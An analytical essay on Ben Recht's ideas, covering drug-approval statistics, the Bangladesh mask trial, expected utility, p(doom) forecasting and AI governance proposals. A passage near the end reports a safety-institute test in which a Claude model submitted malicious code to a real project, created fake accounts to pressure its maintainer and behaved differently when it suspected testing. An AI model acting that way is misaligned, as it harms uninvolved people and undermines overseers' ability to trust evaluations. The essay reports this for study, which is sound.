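If 100 untreated patients and 120 treated patients recover, the correlation between treatment and recovery is 20/√(220 × 180) = 0.1005, and the drug passes. If only 119 treated patients recover, the correlation is 0.095, and the drug fails.

One patient hardly changes the evidence. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in recoveries runs from 0.3 to 19.7 percentage points in the first case and from −0.2 to 19.2 in the second. The choice of test matters as much as the extra patient. Under Fisher's exact test, another standard method, the 120 recoveries give a p-value of about 0.056, and the drug would fail. Recht thinks arguments over which test to use are mostly quibbles, since we have to pick some convention and t might as well be 2. That is reasonable as long as the convention is chosen before the results come in.

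A drug can pass without being worth taking, because the difference needed to pass shrinks as the trial grows. With 20,000 patients in each group, a rise in recoveries from 50 to 51 percent would be enough. A drug that really raised recoveries from 50 to 60 percent would fail the 400-patient trial almost half the time, so failing doesn't show that a drug is useless.

The rule also doesn't give the probability that an approved drug works. A useless drug passes about one trial in 40, because the false alarm rate is 5 percent and half of false alarms point toward harm. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and a trial detects a working drug 80 percent of the time. Then 80 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so more than a fifth of the approved drugs do nothing. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, only 3 percent of the approved drugs would be useless. The rule and its guarantee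 are the same in both cases, but a patient taking an approved drug should be much more confident in the second. This seems to me the clearest reason to keep Recht's distinction.

### The FDA's move to one trial

If drugs had to succeed in two trials, 64 working drugs in the first example above would pass, along with, on average, fewer than one useless drug. However, 16 working drugs that would have passed under a one-trial rule would be rejected.

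The two-trial standard is no longer the default. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 new drugs were most often approved on one study. In February 2026, two FDA leaders made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the normal route in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). According to BioSpace's *It's Official*, they granted that requiring two trials has a "powerful theoretical basis" for reducing false positives. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

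The change fits Recht's account in one way, since officials changed the standard without learning anything new about a particular drug. But the new standard is less like his formula than the old one was. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* lists what can count as confirmatory evidence, including animal studies, results for similar drugs and knowledge of how the drug acts in the body. There is no t/√n for such evidence, so someone at the FDA has to judge what it shows, which is ex post inference. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but it asks for statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05".

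### The mask trial in Bangladesh

Recht argued about a trial of masks in Bangladesh long before he wrote his general theory. Until June 2020, the World Health Organization declined to recommend masks to the public, citing a lack of randomized trials in communities. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, ran such a trial with 342,183 adults in 600 rural villages. They paired the villages by population and by recorded COVID cases, then randomly chose one village in each pair for an eight-week campaign. Staff handed out free masks, reminded people in markets and mosques to wear them, and recruited local leaders as role models. The villages were at least two kilometers apart to limit spillovers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Mask Distribution and Promotion on Mask Uptake and Covid-19*.

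Mask-wearing rose from 13.3 percent in the comparison villages to 42.3 percent in the mask villages. The main health measure was the share of people who reported COVID-like symptoms and then tested positive for antibodies. It was 0.76 percent in the comparison villages and 0.68 percent in the mask villages. After adjustment, this was a relative fall of about 9 percent, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 18 percent. Reported symptoms fell by nearly 12 percent.

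When the team released its data, Recht (2021) counted 1,106 cases in the comparison villages and 1,086 in the mask villages, a difference of 20. He thought a 10 percent effect was too small to matter, whatever its p-value, and contrasted it with the mRNA vaccines, which cut the risk of illness about twentyfold.

Jason Abaluck, a Yale economist who helped lead the trial, replied on the blog Marginal Revolution in *Jason Abaluck writes me about masks and the Bangladesh RCT study*. He points out that the mask villages had more people in the study, so equal rates of illness would have produced more cases there. Allowing for this, he puts the reduction at 105 cases. The team had said in advance that it would compare rates, and he calls switching to raw counts "reverse p-hacking". (P-hacking is trying different analyses until one is significant.) He also notes that the campaign got only about three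 people in ten to start wearing masks. A simple extrapolation to everyone would give a reduction of a third.

Abaluck is right that the raw count is a poor measure if the extra people were like everyone else. In *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) examine why they were there. Households entered the study in two steps. First, staff who weren't supposed to know which villages would get masks mapped the homes, and they mapped 4.5 percent more in the mask villages. Then staff who did know asked for consent. According to the paper, these staff recorded households as absent 1.4 times as often in the comparison villages. The study included 156,938 people in the comparison villages and 170,497 in the mask villages, a difference of 9 percent. Chance assignment of villages would almost never produce a gap that large.

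The mask villages had 2 percent fewer cases than the control villages but 9 percent more people, and most of the difference in case rates comes from the difference in population. How much this matters depends on the 13,559 extra people. If they were as likely as their neighbors to become cases, the mask villages would have had about 1,200 cases without the campaign, which means it prevented roughly 115. If they were half as likely, it prevented about 68, a reduction of 6 percent. The effect shrinks to Recht's 20 only if they almost never became cases. Chikina and colleagues concede that so large a difference may be unlikely. They worry more broadly that a team member's visit could also change who reports symptoms, and only people who reported symptoms gave blood. Abaluck accepts that risk but says the bias could go either way, since people in the mask villages might have paid more attention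 to their symptoms.

The two sides also disagree about statistical significance. In *The cult of statistical significance and the Bangladesh Mask RCT* (2021), Recht explains that people in one village tend to get sick together, so each adds less information than an independent person would. With an average of m people per village and a correlation ρ between neighbors, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of

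design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is about 570. Recht estimated ρ at 0.007, which gives a factor of about 5 and reduces the effective sample size from 342,183 people to fewer than 70,000. The table compares his results with the others. His p-values are doubled there because he tested for an effect in only one direction.

| Test of the main health measure | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Recht, treating people as independent | 0.02 |
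| Recht, allowing for villages | 0.28 |
| Abaluck and colleagues' regression | Just under 0.05 |
| Abaluck and colleagues' reshuffling of villages within pairs | 0.14 |
| Chikina and colleagues' paired test of rates | 0.24 |
| Chikina and colleagues' paired test of counts | 0.97 |

Recht's second figure is probably too pessimistic, because his test doesn't use the pairing of villages, which removes some of the differences between them. But the result of the trial team's reshuffling test, which relies on little beyond the random assignment, is also not significant at the 0.05 level.

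By Recht's own theory, Abaluck should win the argument over counts and rates, because his team fixed its measure in advance. Recht's best reply is that an ex ante guarantee holds only if people carry out the procedure as planned. The team assigned villages at random, but staff who knew the assignments then helped determine who was in the study. The trial shows convincingly that the campaign got people to wear masks. It is decent but shaky evidence that the campaign reduced COVID, and the reanalysis gives no reason to believe that masks don't work.

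The trial still served as regulation. The government of Bangladesh asked the team and a large charity, BRAC, to extend the program to 81 million people, and officials in Pakistan, India and Nepal adopted versions of it. The team estimated the cost at about $1.50 per person, or $10,000 to $52,000 per life saved. At that price even a small effect could be worthwhile, so Recht was too quick to dismiss a 10 percent effect. The cost per life saved would double, though, if the true effect were half as large.

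### Why the rule depends on causes

That calculation shows the main weakness in Recht's theory. An approval rule is worth following only if the things it approves tend to work, and the guarantee behind t/√n, that a useless drug passes only one trial in 40, depends on random assignment. If doctors gave a useless drug to their healthiest patients, it could pass nearly every time, and a larger trial would make approval more certain. The guarantee is therefore a claim about cause and effect.

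Recht can answer that a regulator needs only a rule that does well over many drugs, not certainty about each one. This good answer explains why a strict line between 119 and 120 recoveries can be sensible policy. But for a rule to do well here still means that it approves drugs that help people.

His criticism of other trials relies on the same standard. A later study emailed participants instructions either to wear masks in public or not to, and then a survey about their symptoms. In *Adam Cifu and Vinay Prasad are Both Wrong about A New Masking Trial*, Recht objects that nobody saw a participant wear a mask or examined anyone who was sick. Among those who answered the survey, 9 percent of the mask group and 12 percent of the other group reported symptoms, but only 80 percent of the mask group answered, compared with 87 percent of the other group. Recht wants to throw the study away because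 it doesn't show what masks do, which is a fair complaint about causal inference. A trial can have a similar problem without any survey. *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness* found that giving out masks in Guinea-Bissau had no significant effect on illness or deaths, but it also reports that too few people wore them.

### How researchers discovered vitamins

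Recht also says it is hard to find a great scientific discovery that randomized controlled trials alone made possible. The best answer to Kun's question about other ways of knowing is in Recht's series on vitamins.

Beriberi is a disease of the nerves that can leave people unable to walk. The Dutch doctor Christiaan Eijkman went to Batavia, now Jakarta, to study it. In *The Vital Amines* (2026), Recht writes that Eijkman was convinced an infection caused the disease. But Eijkman's observations of chickens, and another researcher's observations in prisons, suggested that brown rice contained something that white rice lacked.

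Meanwhile, researchers at the University of Wisconsin were feeding each group of cows a single type of grain. According to *Ratts of the Capital* (2026), the chemist Elmer McCollum thought this was probably hopeless because a herd took half a decade to mature. He and Marguerite Davis worked with rats instead, and found that they could start and stop the rats' growth with an extract of milk or egg yolk. A team at Yale changed a single rat's diet many times over its life and compared its growth with its earlier record. Casimir Funk named the missing substances in a survey article thirty years after Eijkman's first observations.

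In *Learning From the Mess*, Recht (2026) stresses how much of this work was wrong. McCollum's first paper on nutrition ruled out vitamins and attributed the results to how the food tasted. The Yale team failed to replicate it but learned something from the failure. A German doctor, Wilhelm Stepp, had roughly the right answer, but his mice died too quickly for a lack of vitamin A to be the cause. Recht doubts that better statistics would have sped things up. He thinks the researchers all had practical goals, such as curing beriberi or feeding cattle, so they kept changing things to see what happened.

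This is a real answer to Kun, but the methods are less foreign to the usual view than Recht's language suggests. Feeding a rat an extract, taking it away and giving it back is a controlled test of a cause. It works without random assignment because the effect is large and appears quickly. *For All The Cows* (Recht, 2026) gives a modern example, a graph of patients' weight as they start and stop taking the weight-loss drug semaglutide. A graph like that could not show a 9 percent fall in a disease that the Bangladesh study recorded in fewer than one person in a hundred. For effects that small, we have to either run a large, careful trial or act without knowing. We also can't learn from the history of one success how many false ideas from the same period survived because nobody tested them properly.

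The cows that ate only wheat became thin, and their calves died within a day. The team suspected a poison in the wheat but never found one. McCollum later decided that these cows had received only grain and straw, while the corn and oat groups had also eaten the leaves of their plants. Assigning the cows to diets at random wouldn't have prevented that mistake, because somebody had to look at the feed to catch it.

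## Expected utility, forecasts of catastrophe and the governance of AI

Unlike an approval rule such as the FDA's, expected-utility reasoning requires an opinion about how likely a drug is to work. It also requires a value for every outcome, but people can apply it to decisions that no trial could settle, including how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The argument from consistent preferences

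John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard argument for expected utility in 1944. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. Suppose no outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Finally, suppose that mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two she prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that she then chooses as if she had given every outcome a number and were maximizing the expected value of that number.

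The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the lowest chance of the best outcome that the decision maker would accept in exchange for it, if the alternative were the worst. The farmer in the earlier example can harvest a sure crop worth 60 today or wait for a 70 percent chance of a crop worth 100, with a crop worth 20 otherwise. If a crop of 20 would mean losing the farm, the farmer might refuse to wait unless the chance of the good crop was at least 80 percent. The sure crop then has a utility of 0.8 and waiting has only 0.7, so a farmer who maximizes expected utility should be cautious and harvest today, even though waiting yields a larger crop on average.

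People who break the axioms can end up paying for nothing. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade and end up with the item she started with. The rule about mixing is less obvious. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that many people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. If such a person has a ticket with a 25 percent chance of winning $3,000, she will pay a dollar to change the prize to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, because that makes her overall chance of $4,000 20 percent. If the ticket wins, she will pay another dollar to change the prize back to a certain $3,000, so she will have spent two dollars to get the prize the ticket originally offered.

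She could foresee the second trade and refuse the first, so the argument doesn't prove that every violation is foolish. The assumption that she can rank everything is a bigger problem for public decisions. The town divided between a playground and a fire station has no such ranking, and a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each voter is consistent. Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to people who supply their own probabilities. His axioms require consistency but don't require the probabilities to be accurate, so one person can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand and another at one in two, and both can satisfy every axiom.

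### A rule for prescribing a drug

Recht thinks people give expected utility too much credit as a general guide to decisions. But he says it "buys you a path forward for policy" when the people affected agree to use it. They have to state their model of the world and what they value. Somebody can then compute the best rule and publish it before any results come in.

Recht's example is a policy for giving a drug to people who test positive for a disease. It follows the usual Bayesian method, in which the decision-maker starts with a prior probability, updates it on new information, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (Jessica, 2025) illustrates this method with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Recht gives no numbers, so suppose that 1 percent of people have the disease, and that the test detects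 90 percent of the sick (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of the healthy (its specificity).

Of 10,000 people, 100 are sick, and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 495 of them test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90/585, or about 15 percent, chance of being sick.

Say that treating a sick person gains 10 units of value. If treating a healthy person costs 1, treating everyone who tests positive gains 900 and costs 495, so it is worthwhile. If it costs 2, the total cost is 990, and the clinic should leave them alone. The general rule is to treat after a positive test if

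sensitivity/(1 − specificity) > (cost/gain) × (healthy people/sick people)

The left side is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The right side is 9.9 when the cost is 1 and 19.8 when it is 2.

The clinic can't learn from the test data whether to set the harm of treating someone who doesn't need the drug at 1 or 2. That depends on how bad the side effects are compared with leaving a sick person untreated. When the decision is close, the prevalence matters just as much. With the harm set at 2, the decision flips if 1.1 percent of people are sick instead of 1 percent. But the clinic can measure the prevalence and ask patients about side effects, and it can do both again next year.

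### Recht on AI safety and p(doom)

Recht's early complaint about AI safety was that its developers worried about the wrong harms. jmason.ie's *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (2025) reproduces passages from his post of that title. He accuses these developers of worrying about paperclip factories that kill humanity, and robots that kill a pet on the way to fetch coffee, while ignoring decades of warnings about people interacting with synthetic text. By then there were reports of a suicide, a public psychotic break, and users in despair after a company changed the model behind an AI companion. To anyone who dismisses these as anecdotes, he offers a randomized trial that he says shows chatbots make people miserable, and asks, "Now what?" The question is a good one under his own theory of trials, because nobody had agreed in advance what such a result would oblige a company to do. Still, a company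 that is careless about its users' mental health can be right to worry about losing control of its systems.

People with that second worry often state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the labs are "gambling with our lives", a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10 percent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, identifies the colleague as Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, and treats giving a p(doom) as making up a number because the subject is too complicated.

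The 1 percent in the drug example is a count of sick people, whereas Hubinger's 10 percent is a degree of belief. In *Matters of Degree* (2026), Recht complains that people move between the two as if there were formal rules for doing so. Weather forecasters do it when they run many simulations of the atmosphere and turn the share with rain into a degree of belief that it will rain on Sunday. They can at least check thousands of old forecasts against what happened, which nobody can do for forecasts of human extinction.

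Recht also doubts that a good record would prove much. In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026), he describes "defensive forecasting", a family of methods that choose each new prediction to offset past errors. In the simplest case, a forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30 percent of days announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. It then rains on 30 percent of days, so the record looks perfect. Defensive forecasting can produce such a record even if the rate keeps changing. So reliable percentages don't show that a forecaster understands anything, although knowledge still improves a forecast, as the parole officer's did.

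Forecasters have also become better at ordinary questions than Recht's tone suggests. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on them. He lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policy depends on this kind of question, because a government that knew the risk of catastrophe was 10 percent would still need to know how much a given law would lower it.

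### The population models of the 1970s

In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Recht compares AI forecasters with people who predicted ecological collapse half a century ago. He criticizes detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about AI systems that become superhuman and escape control, more than any one person's p(doom). Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added charts from a computer model called World3. In both cases, Recht says, a quantity grows exponentially, disaster follows, and anyone who doubts it is accused of ignoring science. He thinks the computer mainly made these warnings seem objective.

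World3 grew out of the work of Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer. In *Limits to Simulated Growth* (2026), Recht explains that Forrester defended simulations much as others defend explicit objectives. Forrester argued that policymakers already rely on models in their heads, and that a computer model lets people see and adjust the assumptions. According to his model of cities, job programs, training, federal aid and low-cost housing were causing urban decay. Recht suggests that the simulation matched Forrester's politics. In a model where small changes can have surprising effects, one bad assumption can too.

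The comparison holds up better for Ehrlich than for *The Limits to Growth*. Ehrlich was plainly wrong. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown faster. Recht also writes that the doom of *The Limits to Growth* "did not play out", but that is premature. By Recht's own account, Forrester predicted the end by 2071, and the book projected that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends continued. It also presented several scenarios, not one forecast. When the analyst Gaya Herrington compared them with later data in 2021, two scenarios fitted best, and the data could not yet distinguish between them. Growth stops in both within the next couple of decades, but only one ends in collapse.

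The date set by another forecast has passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to human population in which each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so that the total becomes infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the forecast was partly a joke. Von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to regulate population like a thermostat.

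The history is a good reason to ask what might slow a rapid trend, but a poor reason to assume that something will. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did over the past 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were furthest off. Recht also includes climate activists in his comparison, although he has more sympathy for them. Including them weakens the comparison, because the planet has warmed much as climate scientists projected. Good warnings, like bad ones, can have an apocalyptic tone and a steep curve.

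Some warnings also aim to prevent what they describe, which makes them hard to grade. Recht himself calls such forecasts "self-negating" in *Fall Semester Announcements* (2026). *Into the Waves* (2026) discusses the Imperial College report of March 2020, which came from a simulation with over 900 parameters, almost all of them unknown. The report projected 510,000 COVID deaths in the UK if the government did nothing, and 20,000 under an aggressive shutdown. The UK did shut down, and far more than 20,000 people died. But because every government acted, nobody can check the larger figure, which did most to justify the policy.

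### Forecast and diagnosis

Recht explains in *The Doom Franchise* why AI forecasts nevertheless keep coming true. He says the scenarios come from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, whose companies then spend enormous sums to make them happen. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts." Todd's results fit this explanation, since the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic and what they promised in six months usually arrived in six to 18. But the leaders may also just have known more about their own products.

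In *The Reverent in the Right* (2026), Recht contrasts forecasts, which tell people what will happen, with diagnoses, which identify what is driving events so that people can do something about it. In his view, the drivers are concentrated power and an endless appetite for growth. He recommends essays written before 2020 by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who described the beliefs of people building AI. Cegłowski thought believers in Silicon Valley were working from the list of powers in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes hacking, strategizing and social manipulation.

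Recht concedes that automated coding "came to pass" and that none of the critics he prefers would have expected it to work so well. He adds that Anthropic had it in its plans in 2021. These critics therefore understood the companies' motives better than they understood the technology, and a regulator needs to understand both.

The "design documents" argument also covers only half of what the scenarios describe. Companies plan to build very capable systems, and Recht gives good reasons to think that money and effort can get them there. But they could lose control of those systems without anyone planning it. The fear is that engineers will build something they can't direct, and his remark that engineering "is all about control" assumes that this won't happen. If anything, he makes the warnings more urgent, because he agrees that powerful companies are trying hard to build such systems.

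### Acting without a probability

People can justify a precaution without agreeing on p(doom). Suppose it costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe by d. It is worth taking if

d > C/L

If the harm from the catastrophe would be 1,000 times the cost of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone with a p(doom) of 2 percent and someone with a p(doom) of 50 percent can both accept that threshold. They still need a rough estimate of d, the size of the reduction, and forecasters find that conditional question hard. The rule also fails if people treat extinction as infinitely bad. Any precaution then passes, however expensive, as long as someone can imagine it helping, and the opposite precaution may pass for the same reason.

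A government that lets companies release any model they like has made a decision, even if it refuses to estimate the risk, and that decision is sensible only if the risk is small. Recht doesn't really disagree, since he wants people to prepare. In *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), he says that nobody can predict the time and place of an earthquake, but that knowing roughly how often they happen helps with building codes and emergency plans. Budget forecasts for new laws are usually wrong, but they give officials a common basis for decisions. He thinks the approach that works is to imagine what might go wrong and plan the response.

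Recht makes the point more strongly in *Qualitative Forecasts* (2026), where he says that what is possible comes first and "What is probable is always secondary." He also dislikes it when modelers excuse bad results with "we said there was a chance." This complaint is fair, because a probability strictly between zero and one never rules anything out. But a government that can afford to prepare for only five of twenty frightening scenarios has to judge which are more likely.

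His account of engineering has a more serious gap. In it, a team runs a system until something unexpected happens, then patches the design and continues. The team gives up on the design only when the failure is too catastrophic or nobody can find a patch. This is sensible for a website or a parole office, but if the first serious failure might be irreversible, people have to decide beforehand how much evidence of safety they want, and they can learn little from past success.

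Some evidence about AI doesn't depend on extrapolating a curve. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

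This is closer to what Recht calls a diagnosis, meaning a specific fault that researchers can reproduce and try to correct. Nobody can turn it into a probability of extinction. Recht wants Anthropic's newly rich employees to help build truly open models, so that outsiders can do this kind of safety auditing in public. Public auditing would help, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model if the auditors find something alarming.

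### Limiting AI by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂, … p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N words that actually came next in a text, then

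perplexity = 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower scores are better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

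Recht doesn't mention the proposal in any of the posts above, so what follows extends his ideas and isn't his verdict. The proposal has the form he likes in an ex ante policy, because companies would know the limit in advance and would have to argue in public for a looser one. It would also be a system of the kind he praises at the end of his paper on bureaucracy, which is well-run, shared decision-making on a global scale.

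The weak part is the measure, perplexity. By metrical determinism, choosing it determines how a company will comply, which may not involve making a less capable model. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 and always writes the most probable word. The company could flatten the probabilities so that the correct word gets 0.3 but is still the most probable. Perplexity would rise from 2 to 3.3, and the model would write the same text. An auditor might catch that, but reinforcement learning could add ability that perplexity hardly reflects.

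Drug trials don't have this problem to the same degree, because random assignment keeps a company from choosing which patients get its drug. A theorem also supports the t/√n rule, but no theorem connects a given perplexity with safety. Deciding what counts as "adequate safeguards" would require the same sort of judgment as deciding what counts as confirmatory evidence for the FDA. Recht's ideas therefore support a binding limit with several measures, outside auditors and a scheduled review, and count against any agreement that treats one number as proof that a system is safe.

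### Handing decisions to AI

In November, AI leaders disagreed over whether humans or AI should make decisions. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, favored keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors giving up human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

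Recht hasn't discussed this quarrel in these posts either, but Amodei's distinction resembles the line in Recht's book that machines can make decisions and only people can choose. In the drug example, an AI might estimate the prevalence better than any doctor, design a better test and ask thousands of patients about side effects. Somebody would still have to decide whether the harm to healthy people counts as 1 or 2, and the patients have a claim to make that decision even if the machine is cleverer than they are.

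However, tasks and governing overlap. A self-driving car has to trade speed against the safety of pedestrians, so whoever sets its objective is making a small governing decision. Keeping people in charge can also lead to deaths. As in Meehl's old argument, if an AI makes reliably better medical decisions by the patients' own standards, a doctor who overrules it out of pride harms them.

Recht's paper contains a useful test for such cases. He says an important property of rules is that people can change them when the results conflict with their values. A hospital passes if it lets an AI choose treatments under a published rule, with a yearly review and someone who can stop it. A permanent transfer of power to a superintelligent system fails, however good its decisions are at first. The difficult cases are in between. If doctors lose their skills by deferring to software, as Recht fears, then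 after twenty years a hospital board might still have the legal right to switch the system off but have no one left who could do its work.
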